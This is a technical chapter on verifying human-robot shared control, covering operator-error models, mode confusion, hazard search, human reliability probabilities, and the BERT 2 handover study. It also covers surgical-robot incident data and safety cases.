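Engineers can also do without a model and assume the operator might do anything at any time, as in the proof about the surgical robot. This is useless when the operator can always cause a failure, as Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) point out in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*. A pilot can always crash the aircraft, so the check fails for every design.

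### Task models with inserted errors

A task model divides a job into activities, and each activity into single actions such as pressing a key. Human-factors engineers already write such models when they design displays and training. In the notation that Bolton and colleagues use, each activity is ready, executing or done. Conditions determine when the person may start an activity, when to repeat it and when it is complete.

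Software translates the task model into the model checker's language and combines it with a model of the machine. The first check assumes that the operator follows the procedure exactly. For the next check, the software replaces each action with a small structure that also lets the operator omit it, repeat it or do something else. The engineer sets a maximum number of errors, because without a limit the operator could again do anything.

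Suppose a worker guides a robot arm by hand, and the motors carry the weight of the arm and its tool. The software calculates the necessary force from a tool weight that the worker types in. The arm is parked with its brakes on, a 1-kilogram gripper fitted and "1 kg" on the screen. To use a 5-kilogram gripper, the worker must fit it, enter the new weight and squeeze the enabling switch, which releases the brakes. The safety property is

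□¬(brakes released ∧ entered weight ≠ actual weight)

It holds if the worker makes no errors. If the worker may skip one step, there are four runs to check:

| Step skipped | Gripper fitted | Weight entered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 kg | 5 kg | The arm is balanced |
| Fitting the gripper | 1 kg | 5 kg | The arm rises |
| Entering the weight | 5 kg | 1 kg | The arm sinks |
| Squeezing the switch | 5 kg | 5 kg | The brakes stay on |

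If the worker forgets to enter the weight, the arm sinks with a force of about 39 newtons, the weight of the unentered 4 kilograms, and may come down on the worker's other hand. The model checker returns this run as a counterexample.

Keeping the brakes on after a change of gripper until the worker enters a weight is only a partial repair. A second check still finds the run in which the worker enters 5 kilograms without having changed the gripper. The repair also fails if the worker types the wrong number, but the check reveals this only if the model includes wrong entries. A better repair is to keep the brakes on if the entered weight differs from the load measured by the arm's sensors. This covers all three errors, as long as the sensors are accurate.

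### When correcting a mistake causes the accident

Bolton and colleagues tested their method on a model of a radiation therapy machine, loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has an electron mode and an X-ray mode, which uses about 100 times as much beam current and needs a spreader in front of the beam to weaken it. The safety property is that the beam never fires at X-ray power with the spreader out of place.

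The property held when the operator made no errors. With one error allowed, the model checker found a violation in 44 seconds:

1. The operator wants the electron mode but presses X instead of E. The machine sets X-ray power and moves the spreader into place.
2. The operator sees the wrong treatment on the screen, goes back and presses E.
3. The spreader moves out, but the power takes longer to fall.
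4. The screen shows that the beam is ready. The operator fires it at X-ray power with no spreader.

The display allowed the operator to notice and correct the mistake, but the accident still happened because the machine had not finished responding to the correction. An engineer who considered only uncorrected mistakes would have missed this hazard.

The repair was to show the beam as ready only once the power was right. The property then held with up to four errors. But each extra error makes the check much larger. The original model had 1,648 states with no errors, and the repaired model had 114,708 with one error. In separate benchmarks, some models with eight errors took more than an hour to check, and one exceeded the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

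The failure closely resembles one in the real Therac-25, which is good evidence that the method can find serious design faults, though it does not show how many the method misses. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser compare two earlier ways of generating errors in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*. One altered the visible actions, as above, and the other started from lapses of attention. On the radiation machine and a pain-medication pump, neither could reproduce the failures that the other had found. Their new method covers both kinds of error, and it found known and previously unknown failures in the firing procedures of an Apache helicopter. The gaps in the older methods are a reason not to rely on a single method of generating errors when it finds no failures.

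### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when the operator loses track of which mode the automation is in. In shared control, this often means misjudging who is in control. To analyse it, engineers need one model of the machine and another of what the operator believes about it. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, describes Programmable User Models, a family of cognitive models that represent the two separately.

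Suppose a wheelchair brakes for obstacles in assisted mode but not in manual mode. Its user believes that the mode changes only when someone presses a button. In fact, the chair also drops into manual mode when sunlight blinds its sensor, and the only sign is a small lamp. A model checker can run both models together and test the property

□¬(actual mode = manual ∧ believed mode = assisted ∧ approaching an obstacle)

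It finds a violation within three events: the user switches assistance on, sunlight blinds the sensor, and the user drives towards a wall. The opposite mistake, believing the chair is in manual mode when assistance is on, is less dangerous here, although the user may fight the chair's corrections.

Whether the user can discover the mistake in time depends partly on when the assistance normally acts, and the filter that interferes least leaves the least time to notice that it is off. At 1.5 metres per second on a dry floor, the simple barrier rule from the section on safety filters acts 3 metres from a wall, while the last-resort filter acts only at 1.13 metres, the chair's stopping distance. A user who is used to the simple rule therefore has up to 1.25 seconds to notice that the chair is not slowing and to start braking, but one who waits for the last-resort filter has no time left.

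The designer could make the chair stop when the sensor fails and stay stopped until the user acknowledges the change. The checker should then find no violation, because the chair cannot approach anything until the user's belief is correct.

### Searching a workplace for hazards

In a workshop, the danger also depends on where everyone is. A group in Milan accounted for this in a method called SAFER-HRC. *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification* (Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues, 2018) describes the robot, the operators and the workspace in one temporal-logic model. The model divides the workspace into locations and records whether each has sharp edges or obstructions. It also gives every robot part and body part a location and a rough speed, such as "low" or "high".

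In the model, the robot starts an action as soon as its conditions are met, while an operator may start at any moment within a time limit, or not at all. The model therefore includes hesitation and omission but not their causes. An operator in the wrong place poses the same physical hazard whether the cause is fatigue or a misunderstanding.

A formula defines each hazard. For example, a crushing hazard exists when a moving robot part meets a body part where an obstruction prevents escape. The risk score combines the severity of the injury with the sum of the ratings for frequency, probability and avoidability. The initial ratings are cautious: 5 for frequency, at least 2 for probability and 5 for avoidability, so their sum is at least 12.

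A program called Zot then looks for a sequence of events that satisfies

S ∧ ¬P

S describes every way the work can proceed. P requires that whenever a risk exceeds the limit, a protective measure brings it back down by the next time step. If Zot finds no sequence allowed by S that violates P, the model is safe for the length of work examined. If it finds one, a human assessor chooses a measure, such as a lower speed or a force limit, and runs the check again.

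Vicentini and colleagues applied this to a workplace where two operators and a mobile robot arm prepare pallets for machine tools. The operators can swap places, join each other or take over each other's work. In one task, they program the arm by hand-guiding it. The model had 69 locations and divided each operator's body into five segments.

The first analysis found 60 instances of 27 different hazards, and 45% were related to unintended use. In one, an operator bends down at the wrong moment and the arm hits their head. In another, an operator starts picking parts from a bin, which is the robot's job. Brief impacts made up 73% of the hazards. These are harder for an assessor to spot than crushing points because they can happen anywhere along the arm's path.

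Modelling took several days, and each run then took about 20 minutes. Vicentini and colleagues consider the result more complete than an average manual assessment. They also say the method takes less effort than a thorough manual assessment, based on the experience of some of the team. Comparing the result with an independent team's manual assessment of the same workplace would have been a stronger test. The method assumes that every protective measure works, and its scores rank risks but don't predict how often people will be hurt.

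### Models in which better actions are more likely

To calculate how often an accident would happen, an engineer needs to know how likely each action is. A common choice model makes better actions more likely without assuming that people always choose the best one:

P(a) = e^(β · Q(a)) / Σ e^(β · Q(b))

Here Q(a) is the value of action a to the operator, and the sum covers every available action b. The constant β measures how consistently the operator chooses well. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain.

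Suppose a wheelchair user can pass a pillar on either side, and value is measured in seconds saved. With β = 1, the user picks the faster route 73% of the time if it saves one second and 95% of the time if it saves three. These probabilities can go into a Markov model, from which a tool such as PRISM can calculate the probability of a crash. The strategies that inverse reinforcement learning estimated for wheelchair users belong to the same family.

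The model's predictions depend on how the modeller divides up the actions. If going left and going right are equally good, the model gives each a probability of 50%. If the modeller splits "left" into "left slowly" and "left quickly", and all three actions are equally good, the probability of going left rises to 67%, although nothing about the user has changed.

The model also predicts that people rarely make mistakes that lose them much time. With β = 1, a mistake that wastes ten seconds has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. This makes sense when people compare their options, but someone who forgets a bank card in a cash machine has not compared anything. Replacing the card takes far longer than ten seconds, yet people make such errors about 5% of the time when the design makes them more likely. Choice models are therefore better suited to decisions about routes than to forgotten steps.

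Realistic data are also hard to find. Askarpour notes that location data from phones and cameras can show a person crossing a room but not handing a part to a gripper. Vicentini and colleagues report that several studies combining cognitive models with probabilities used invented data because no real operator data were available.

### Error probabilities from reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make errors in a given job. A widely used method, CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), starts with nine working conditions, including the available time, the time of day, the operator's experience and the quality of the procedures. An analyst judges whether each condition improves performance, impairs it or makes no difference. The score S is the number of conditions that improve performance minus the number that impair it.

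Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, use a revised version of CREAM that turns the score into a probability:

P = 10^(C + aS² + bS + c)

The constants depend on what the person is doing. For carrying out an action, C = −2.412, a = 0.0065, b = −0.286 and c = 0.4079. With S = 4, the exponent is −3.04 and the probability of an error is about 0.09%. The formula gives these probabilities for good, neutral and poor conditions:

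| Type of error | S = 4 | S = 0 | S = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | 0.20% | 1.6% | 19% |
| Interpreting | 1.3% | 7.5% | 57% |
| Planning | 0.23% | 2.5% | 41% |
| Carrying out an action | 0.09% | 1.0% | 18% |

An operator is nearly 200 times as likely to carry out an action wrongly under poor conditions as under good ones, so the estimated risk of error depends heavily on how the analyst judges the conditions.

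Software attaches these probabilities to the possible errors in a task model and translates the result into a form PRISM can analyse. Bolton and colleagues compared two cash machines, one that returns the card before paying out and one that pays out first. People who get their cash first are more likely to forget the card because they have already achieved their goal.

An exact calculation ran for more than 24 hours and then exhausted the computer's memory, so the researchers sampled 25,000 simulated withdrawals instead, which took about 37 seconds. With the machine that pays out first, simulated users left the card behind in 4.5% of withdrawals, significantly more often than with the other machine. The probability of leaving either the card or the cash was 7.3% for the machine that pays out first and 6.4% for the other.

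The 4.5% is close to the roughly 5% found in general studies of this type of error. But the researchers assumed a score of 4 because most people know cash machines well. A score of 3 would have raised the probability of an interpretation error from 1.3% to 2.0%, and a score of 5 would have lowered it to 0.9%. The agreement therefore depends on a score that nobody measured. The comparison between the two machines is more convincing, because the same assumption applies to both. Bolton and colleagues say that their predictions seem high and that relative accuracy matters more.

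They also report that an earlier tool combining CREAM with PRISM accurately predicted undesirable outcomes in community pharmacies, although analysts had to choose the likely error for each task by hand. In *Negative Transfer in Task-Based Human Reliability Analysis*, Bolton, Riabova and colleagues (2023) study negative transfer, in which habits from one machine cause errors on another.

The 2021 method suits machines that do nothing until their user acts, such as cash machines. It has no built-in way to represent random behaviour by the automation or its surroundings. In shared control the automation acts on its own and can be wrong, so the method would need to be extended to cover a typical shared controller.

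### A simulated driver

A cognitive architecture is a program that imitates how people perceive, remember and decide. ACT-R, one of the best known, works in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. In each cycle it takes in what the simulated person sees, selects one rule and carries out the resulting thought or movement. It can imitate forgetting and random variation. But a model checker cannot use an ACT-R model directly, and Askarpour writes that translating such a model takes a lot of time and specialist training.

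*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, by Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (November 2025), avoids a direct translation by learning a simple model from the simulated driver's responses. The driver follows another car on a single-lane road. It looks at the time headway, which is the gap between the cars divided by its own speed, and changes its acceleration by

Δa = k₁ · Δthw + k₂ · (thw − thw_desired) · Δt

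The first term responds to changes in the headway (thw), and the second brings the headway back to the driver's preferred value. At 20 metres per second, a gap of 30 metres is a headway of 1.5 seconds.

A learning algorithm called L* then feeds the simulated driver sequences of headways, each rounded to one of four levels, and records the responses. If two sequences lead to the same responses in every continuation it has tested, the algorithm treats them as leading to the same state. Random tests compare the learned model with the simulated driver, and the algorithm corrects the model where they differ. The resulting model had 13 states and 52 transitions.

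The researchers combined this model with models of the two cars, the sensor errors and a controller with three modes:

| Mode | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No hazard | The car follows the driver's choice |
| Advisory | Low risk | An alert prompts the driver to look again |
| Intervention | High risk | The controller makes the car brake |

The controller judges the risk from the headway and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. UPPAAL TIGA treats the problem as a game (see the section on synthesis), which the controller wins if the car reaches its destination without passing the car in front. The tool found a winning strategy.

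In the last step of the method, engineers test that strategy with the full ACT-R driver. If it fails, they feed the failed run back into the learning algorithm and repeat the process. The case study did not include this loop, which is not guaranteed to end. The paper shows short simulated traces but does not identify them as runs with the full driver.

The guarantee therefore holds only for the 13-state driver, which is much simpler than a person and always responds to the same sequence of headways in the same way. The controller has to handle sensor errors, but not a driver who brakes promptly one day and late the next.

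The learned model also has four transitions for each state, one for each headway level, with no separate input for the alert. The algorithm therefore does not appear to have learned how the driver responds to alerts. This is a serious omission for a shared controller, because the advisory mode works only if the driver reacts.

In nominal mode the car should follow the driver's choice, but in two of the three nominal rows of the traces it does not. The driver chose accelerations of −2 and 0, and the car applied 1 both times. A delay between decision and movement might explain this, but the traces do not show whether it does.

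Even a successful test with the full ACT-R driver would only compare one model with another. Hajnorouzi and colleagues started from a validated driver model, but they modified it, and they acknowledge that tests with real people are still needed.

### Whether anyone can validate a model of a changing person

Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a difficulty for all these models, which is that people differ in age, ability and background, and change over time. People tire during the day, and their abilities improve or decline over months. They adapt to the robot, for example by giving fewer commands as they come to trust it. In CREAM, long experience normally counts as an advantage, but it can also make an operator complacent. A critic could conclude that nobody can validate a model of an operator, because the operator will have changed by the time the tests are finished.

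This objection matters little when engineers use a model to find hazards. If a model checker shows that an arm sinks when a worker forgets to enter a weight, the engineer needs to know only that a worker could forget. The objection is much stronger against a claim that no hazard exists, which fails if people do something the model leaves out. It is stronger still against a claim about probability, which also fails if people make the expected mistakes more often than the model assumes.

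Suppose a safety argument assumes that a wheelchair user misses no more than 1 alarm in 1,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require the user to respond to about 3,000 alarms without missing any, because 0.999^3,000 is just under 0.05. At ten alarms a day, this would take about ten months, and the user may change in that time. A hundred users could produce 3,000 alarms in three days, but combining their results could hide a user who misses far more alarms than the rest. Someone who misses 1 alarm in 20 still has a 21% chance of responding to all 30 of their alarms.

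One response is to assume less about the person. If a chair brakes by itself whenever the user fails to respond, the proof does not need the assumption about alarms. Bolton and colleagues suggested in 2012 that engineers first check the properties that must always hold, using an operator who may do anything, and then use task models for the properties that depend on the operator's behaviour. Assuming less makes the proof much less sensitive to changes in people, but it works only where the machine can prevent the harm, and it often takes authority away from the operator.

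Engineers can also check their assumptions while the system is in use. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of driver-assistance systems that watch the driver's eyes and suggest a break when they detect signs of sleepiness. Those signs are similar in almost everyone, so one simple model is enough. Monitoring works better for gradual changes than for rare lapses, because the first alarm an operator misses may cause an accident. If a safety argument assumes a response within one second, and a user's typical response slows from 0.6 to 0.9 seconds over several weeks, engineers have time to act.

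Fitting the model to each operator accounts for differences between people. The driver model, for instance, has a setting for the driver's preferred headway. Engineers must also refit the model from time to time as the person changes, but refitting can make complacency worse. If a user responds more slowly, the chair brakes earlier after the model is refitted. The user then has less reason to watch the path and may become slower still. A designer can reduce this risk by using the personal model only to time the alerts, keeping the braking limit fixed, and treating slower responses as a reason to retrain the user.

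## Testing in simulation, with people and in service

A proof about a robot applies only if the robot's sensors, timing, hardware and users behave as the model assumes. Testing can check those assumptions because it uses the real parts or close imitations. Even a realistic simulation contains no real people, so *Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?* (Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues) proposes combining formal verification and simulation with trials in which people use the robot.

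In *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) checked the same requirements for a single task by model checking, simulation and experiment. When the results differed, they looked for the mistake in the models, the requirements or the tools.

### One handover, checked in three ways

BERT 2 is a humanoid robot that helps a person assemble a table. It picks up an object and holds it out, and the person says they are ready, looks at the object and pulls gently. The robot then checks whether the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. If all three checks succeed within a time limit, it lets go. The robot and the person both hold the object, and the robot has to judge from its sensors when the person has taken over, though this is not shared control in the narrow sense because the person does not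 steer the robot.

The main requirement was that 95% of handovers should succeed in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory. All three methods can estimate a success rate, and comparing these rates reveals smaller differences than comparing "pass" or "fail" verdicts.

The team wrote a model of about 300 lines for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, in which the person always behaved correctly. The team had no measurements of the sensors, so it guessed that each reading was right 95% of the time. The simulation ran the robot's real control code with a simulated robot body and a simple human head and hand. In the experiments, ten volunteers each practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, then did ten handovers with the real robot.

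| Step | Method | Successful handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model checking | Almost 100% |
| 2 | Simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| 3 | Experiments, 100 handovers | 88% |
| 4 | Corrected simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| 5 | Corrected model | 88.0% |

### Finding the causes of the disagreement

The first model gave almost 100% because a robot that got a wrong reading could take another. A handover failed only if the robot still lacked three good readings after 100 seconds.

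In the simulation, the object sometimes fell out of the robot's hand before the person could take it, which could not happen in the model. The software that judged each run would have missed these drops, because it began checking only after all three sensors had given good readings. The team changed it to start checking when the robot grasped the object.

Before recruiting volunteers, the team had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times. It dropped the object three times, which was more often than the model had predicted but less often than in the simulation.

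In the experiments with volunteers, the robot dropped the object in two of 100 handovers. In the other 98, it failed to detect the person's pull seven times and their hand three times. It missed the pull when volunteers pulled more gently than usual, and missed the hand when the motion-tracking system briefly lost the object.

The team then gave the simulated robot and object more realistic weights, materials and joint limits. They also lowered the simulated person's minimum pull from 5 newtons to 1 and made the tracking system misplace the object in 3.1% of readings. The success rate rose to 87.8%.

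The control software also crashed in one of the 500 new runs, when it timed out while contacting the program that plans the arm's movements and had no way to handle the error. If the real robot crashes once in 500 handovers, 100 experiments have only an 18% chance of showing it. The load on the simulation computer might have caused the crash, but Webster and colleagues included it in their analysis to be cautious.

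Correcting the formal model took longer. With the measured sensor failure rates, it still gave almost 100%. The team had measured failures per handover, but the model applied those rates to each reading and let the robot try again. That would be reasonable if the errors were independent, but a volunteer who pulls too gently at one reading probably still does so at the next. The team changed the model so that each sensor reported only once, then added dropped objects and the crash. The success rate became the product of four probabilities, for detecting the pull, detecting the hand, keeping hold of the object and not crashing:

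0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

### What the final agreement is worth

The three final results lie within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and Webster and colleagues conclude that this gives more confidence than any one method could. But the corrected model multiplies rates that mostly came from the experiments, and the team adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the same experiments, so much of the agreement comes from sharing the experimental data. A stronger test would be to predict the success rate for new volunteers or a heavier object, and then run the experiment.

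If the hundred handovers were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 94%. That range is still narrow enough to show that the robot meets the laboratory requirement and fails the factory one.

The disagreements were more informative than the agreement because they led the team to the missing drops, the badly timed check and the misapplied failure rates. An engineer who had used only the first model would have approved the robot for the factory.

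### Monitors and coverage

Nobody can watch thousands of simulated runs, so software monitors have to check them. Each monitor waits for a condition and then checks whether the required result follows. For example, once the sensors show that the person is ready, a monitor waits for the robot's decision and checks whether the robot let go. If the condition never occurs, the monitor gives no verdict, so engineers count how often each monitor was triggered as one measure of coverage.

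Random human behaviour would seldom trigger some of the monitors, so the team generated tests in two stages. A model checker first found a sequence of human actions that would lead to the situation of interest. Other software then filled in details such as the robot's starting pose and the force of the pull.

Four of the other requirements show why coverage matters:

| Requirement | Experiments passed | Simulations passed | Formal model |
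|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is not ready, the robot keeps hold | Never triggered | 53 of 53 | Always true |
| If the person is ready, the robot hands over the object | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | True with probability 0.88 |
| The robot starts at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| Within 10 cm of the person, the hand moves slower than 250 mm per second | 90 of 90 | Never triggered | Not modelled |

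The first requirement never failed in the experiments because the volunteers were always ready, as instructed, and the last never failed in simulation because the simulated person never came within 10 centimetres. A summary that listed only failures would have made both requirements look safe.

The perfect score for the second requirement in simulation is also misleading. The monitor for that requirement treated the person as ready only when the sensors detected readiness, so a sensor error could never count as a failure. The third row shows a real fault in which the robot sometimes moved too fast when returning to its starting position. The formal model could not have revealed this fault because it did not include speed.

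Coverage also depends on what engineers choose to count. Rashid demonstrated the LeanSafeHRC monitor on seven situations, which together triggered all four of its risk levels but covered only a tiny sample of the possible distances, speeds and forces. The welding-cell controller likewise passed tests of every planned combination on its digital twin, then failed when a second operator entered.

### Searching for situations that cause failures

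Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested shared control directly. A simulated user steers a robot arm towards one of two bottles with a joystick, while the robot infers which bottle the user wants and helps to reach it. The testing software varies both the positions of the bottles and the user's path. It sorts the results into a grid by the distance between the bottles and by how far the user strays from the ideal path. Each cell holds the slowest run found so far. The search works as follows:

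1. The software simulates 100 random scenarios and puts each in its cell.
2. It picks a stored scenario, changes it slightly and simulates the result.
3. It stores the new scenario if its cell is empty or if the robot took longer than in the stored one.

After 10,000 simulations, this search had filled 63% of the grid, compared with 48% for purely random scenarios and 39% for a standard optimiser that looked for the single worst case.

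Random testing does badly here because it hardly ever produces a skilled user. The simulated path has five intermediate points, each up to 5 centimetres off to either side. The combined deviation (the square root of the sum of the squares) stays below 1 centimetre only if all five points are nearly right, which happens by chance about once in 19,000 scenarios.

In one of the most surprising failures, one bottle stood close behind another, and the robot stopped at the first although the user was steering almost perfectly towards the second. Near the first bottle, the software rated it so likely to be the user's goal that the automation cancelled the user's gentle command. A real user could escape by pushing the joystick harder, but would have to push against the robot's commands. With ordinary blending, the search also found collisions like the one in the barrier example. Fontaine and Nikolaidis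 reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm.

Such searches are slow for longer tasks, because one simulated run can take minutes. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict the outcome, so that the software simulates only the most promising scenarios. Their search found failures with nearly perfect users and widely spaced objects, where the earlier search had found none. For the joystick task, whose runs last only seconds, the extra computation took more time than it saved. The search also exposed errors in the simulator. For example, the simulated arm could not reach some objects that the real arm could.

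Other tools focus on unexpected behaviour by people. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, describes how Huck and colleagues search simulations for human actions that lead to hazards. *HRIBench* (2026) generates more than 50 variations of each task by changing the human's timing and movements, and discards physically impossible ones. In its "intruder" scenarios, every robot faces the same schedule of interruptions. This makes comparisons fair, but a real person would change their behaviour in response to the robot.

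None of these searches can show how often a failure will happen in use, because the software selects scenarios that are likely to cause failures.

### From virtual reality to people

Researchers cannot ethically ask a volunteer to put a hand in front of a fast-moving robot arm to see whether the arm stops. The most dangerous situations therefore have the least evidence from real people. Bhatt and colleagues add that a study in which people used the robot freely would need very many participants to reveal rare failures. They instead recreated four failures by having one person copy the simulated user's movements beside a real arm.

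Engineers can approach the real situation in stages. Liu (2023), in *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, sets out a sequence for testing robots that work near people:

| Stage | Person | Robot | What the stage leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | Real, with tracked movements | Simulated | Real motors, and any danger to the person |
| Dummy | Imitation | Real | Human reactions |
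| Human trial | Real | Real | Situations too dangerous to try |

A volunteer in virtual reality can safely reach into the arm's path, but may be bolder than a worker beside a real machine. A dummy can show whether the real arm stops in time and how hard it hits, but it won't flinch or grab the handle. The last stage excludes situations the researchers consider too risky. No stage tests how people respond to a real robot that may hurt them, so some of that evidence can come only from service.

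### Why rare accidents take millions of hours to rule out

A long period without accidents shows that they are rare, but only up to a limit. Suppose accidents occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of having none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3/n

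Engineers therefore need about three million hours without an accident to show that the rate is below one in a million hours. A single robot would have to run continuously for 342 years. The fleet of 1,000 robots from the section on standards, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need 18 months. If one accident occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and the fleet would need nearly two and a half years in total.

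The same rule applies to shorter trials. BERT 2's hand never moved too fast near a person in 90 tests, but this shows only that the true failure rate is probably below about 3.3%.

The calculation also requires conditions to stay the same. A software update can introduce a new fault, so hours from before the update count only if engineers can show that the change did not affect safety. Similarly, hours of use by experienced people are weak evidence that the system is safe for beginners.

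Simulation can accumulate hours faster, but only with many computers. The handover simulation ran at 0.8 times real speed, so three million hours would take 428 years on one laptop and about five months on 1,000. The resulting bound would apply to real people only as far as the simulated people resembled them.

### Reports from operating theatres

Surgical robots have been in service long enough to provide substantial field data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and injuries that a device may have contributed to. Manufacturers and importers must also report malfunctions that could cause death or injury if they happened again.

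Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 adverse event reports from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Most of the robots were da Vinci systems, which reproduce a surgeon's hand movements with small instruments inside the patient. In 1,078 reports, an instrument did something unintended, for example moving without a command or failing to respond. These reports included 52 injuries and two deaths.

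Robots for joint replacement are closer to the shared control described in earlier sections, because some of them hold the surgeon's tool inside a planned boundary. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 FDA reports about hip replacements from 2017 to 2021. In 18 events, the reamer, which hollows out the hip socket, went outside the boundary, and in another 12 the robot moved unexpectedly.

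The newest data come from *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026), which examined 140 reports on joint-replacement robots up to the end of 2025. Of the 45 reports about MAKO, the bone-cutting robot from the first section, nine described cuts beyond the planned limits. Some cuts were 1.5 to 3 millimetres too deep even though the boundary was active.

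### Why the reports seldom give a rate

Calculating a rate requires reliable counts of both problems and operations, and these databases usually have neither. For the American data, Alemzadeh and colleagues took the number of operations from the manufacturer and calculated 0.46 reported malfunctions per 100 operations. Studies by individual hospitals had found an average of 3 per 100, more than six times as many. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports malfunctions in 3.4% of 295 operations with another surgical robot. Hospitals that record every operation can calculate a rate, but 295 operations are too few to measure how often rare injuries occur.

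The number of reports can also change even if the robots stay the same. There were about 550 reports per 100,000 operations each year between 2004 and 2011, and about 1,000 in 2013, after the manufacturer changed its reporting practices and the press began to cover the robots' safety. The rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant from 2007.

Rowe and Rowe could not find out how often surgeons in Australia used each type of robot, so they did not calculate rates of reported problems. Companies had filed 137 of the 140 reports. Since March 2026, Australian hospitals have also had to report such problems, which should improve the count of problems but not the count of operations.

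These gaps have lasting effects. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) still takes its main figures on device problems from the reports of 2000 to 2013, although surgeons now perform more than six million robotic operations a year worldwide.

### Operator error or design error

Reports are even less reliable as evidence of who or what caused an accident. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that 62% of 410 American injury reports involved a device malfunction and 7% a mistake by the surgeon or staff. By contrast, Keenan and colleagues conclude that most malpractice claims over robotic surgery relate to human error. The difference may come largely from how the cases were collected, since a database of device problems attracts reports about devices, while a malpractice claim is usually about a surgeon's conduct.

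Many accidents also have several causes. In one case from the American data, an electronic part failed and the robot could not recover. The surgeon then operated the camera by hand instead of changing to conventional surgery, and the patient was injured after a very long operation. Poor training and troubleshooting procedures probably contributed. Classifying this accident as only a device failure or only a surgeon's mistake would be incomplete.

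The categories in the databases do not reliably group reports of the same fault. Rowe and Rowe found 11 reports of one software fault, a missing warning that a planned cut would notch the thigh bone. The reports were spread across four categories, including "mechanical failure".

A cut beyond a robot's boundary is especially hard to classify as a surgeon's error or a design error. Before cutting, the surgeon touches points on the bone so that the software can match it to the planned operation, which is called registration. If the match is off by 2 millimetres, the robot can enforce its boundary perfectly and still let the surgeon cut 2 millimetres too deep. *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Dretakis and Koutserimpas, 2024) lists wrong registration among the surgeon-related problems. But an engineer could equally call it a design error if the software could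 have detected the poor match and accepted it anyway.

Alemzadeh and colleagues call for better incident logging. For a shared tool, a useful log would include the force the surgeon applied, the measured positions of the tool and bone, and the robot's response. Investigators could then see whether the robot followed its design, but they would still have to decide whether the design should have accounted for the surgeon's mistake.

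## Putting proofs, tests and human models into a safety case

Deciding whether an accident was the operator's error or the designer's is easier if the designer wrote down in advance what the operator would have to do and why that was reasonable. A safety case is the natural place to record this, because it connects proofs, measurements, trials and human models to one overall claim.

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Detailed rules were thought to fall behind in industries that change quickly, so the regulator set goals and the companies had to argue that their designs met them. Offshore oil and the railways followed after major accidents of their own.

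### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began to develop in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a British club of safety engineers, defines six elements:

| Element | Purpose | Example for a wheelchair |
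|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | The chair stops before it touches a wall |
| Strategy | Explains how smaller claims support a larger one | Consider each way the chair could fail to stop |
| Solution | Refers to a piece of evidence | Report on 200 brake tests |
| Context | Sets the scope of a claim | Level indoor floors in one hospital |
| Assumption | States something without support, on purpose | Users do not modify the chair |
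| Justification | Gives the reason for a choice | Heavy users need the longest stopping distance |

Arrows connect each claim to whatever supports it. They must not form a loop, so a team cannot argue both that users notice alarms because their training is good and that the training is good because users notice alarms.

"Assumption" has a narrower meaning in GSN than in a proof. A proof may assume that the brakes slow the chair at a rate of at least 1 metre per second squared, but the safety case should present that statement as a claim supported by brake tests. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends drawing the diagram early in a project, when many claims still depend on assumptions, and refining it as evidence becomes available.

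In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) recommends separating three kinds of argument that engineers often mix together. A risk argument covers how the design controls each hazard. A confidence argument covers why the evidence is trustworthy, for example because a qualified person calibrated the instruments. An operational argument covers what users and maintenance staff must keep doing. Some of its evidence, such as training records and audits, does not exist until people use the system.

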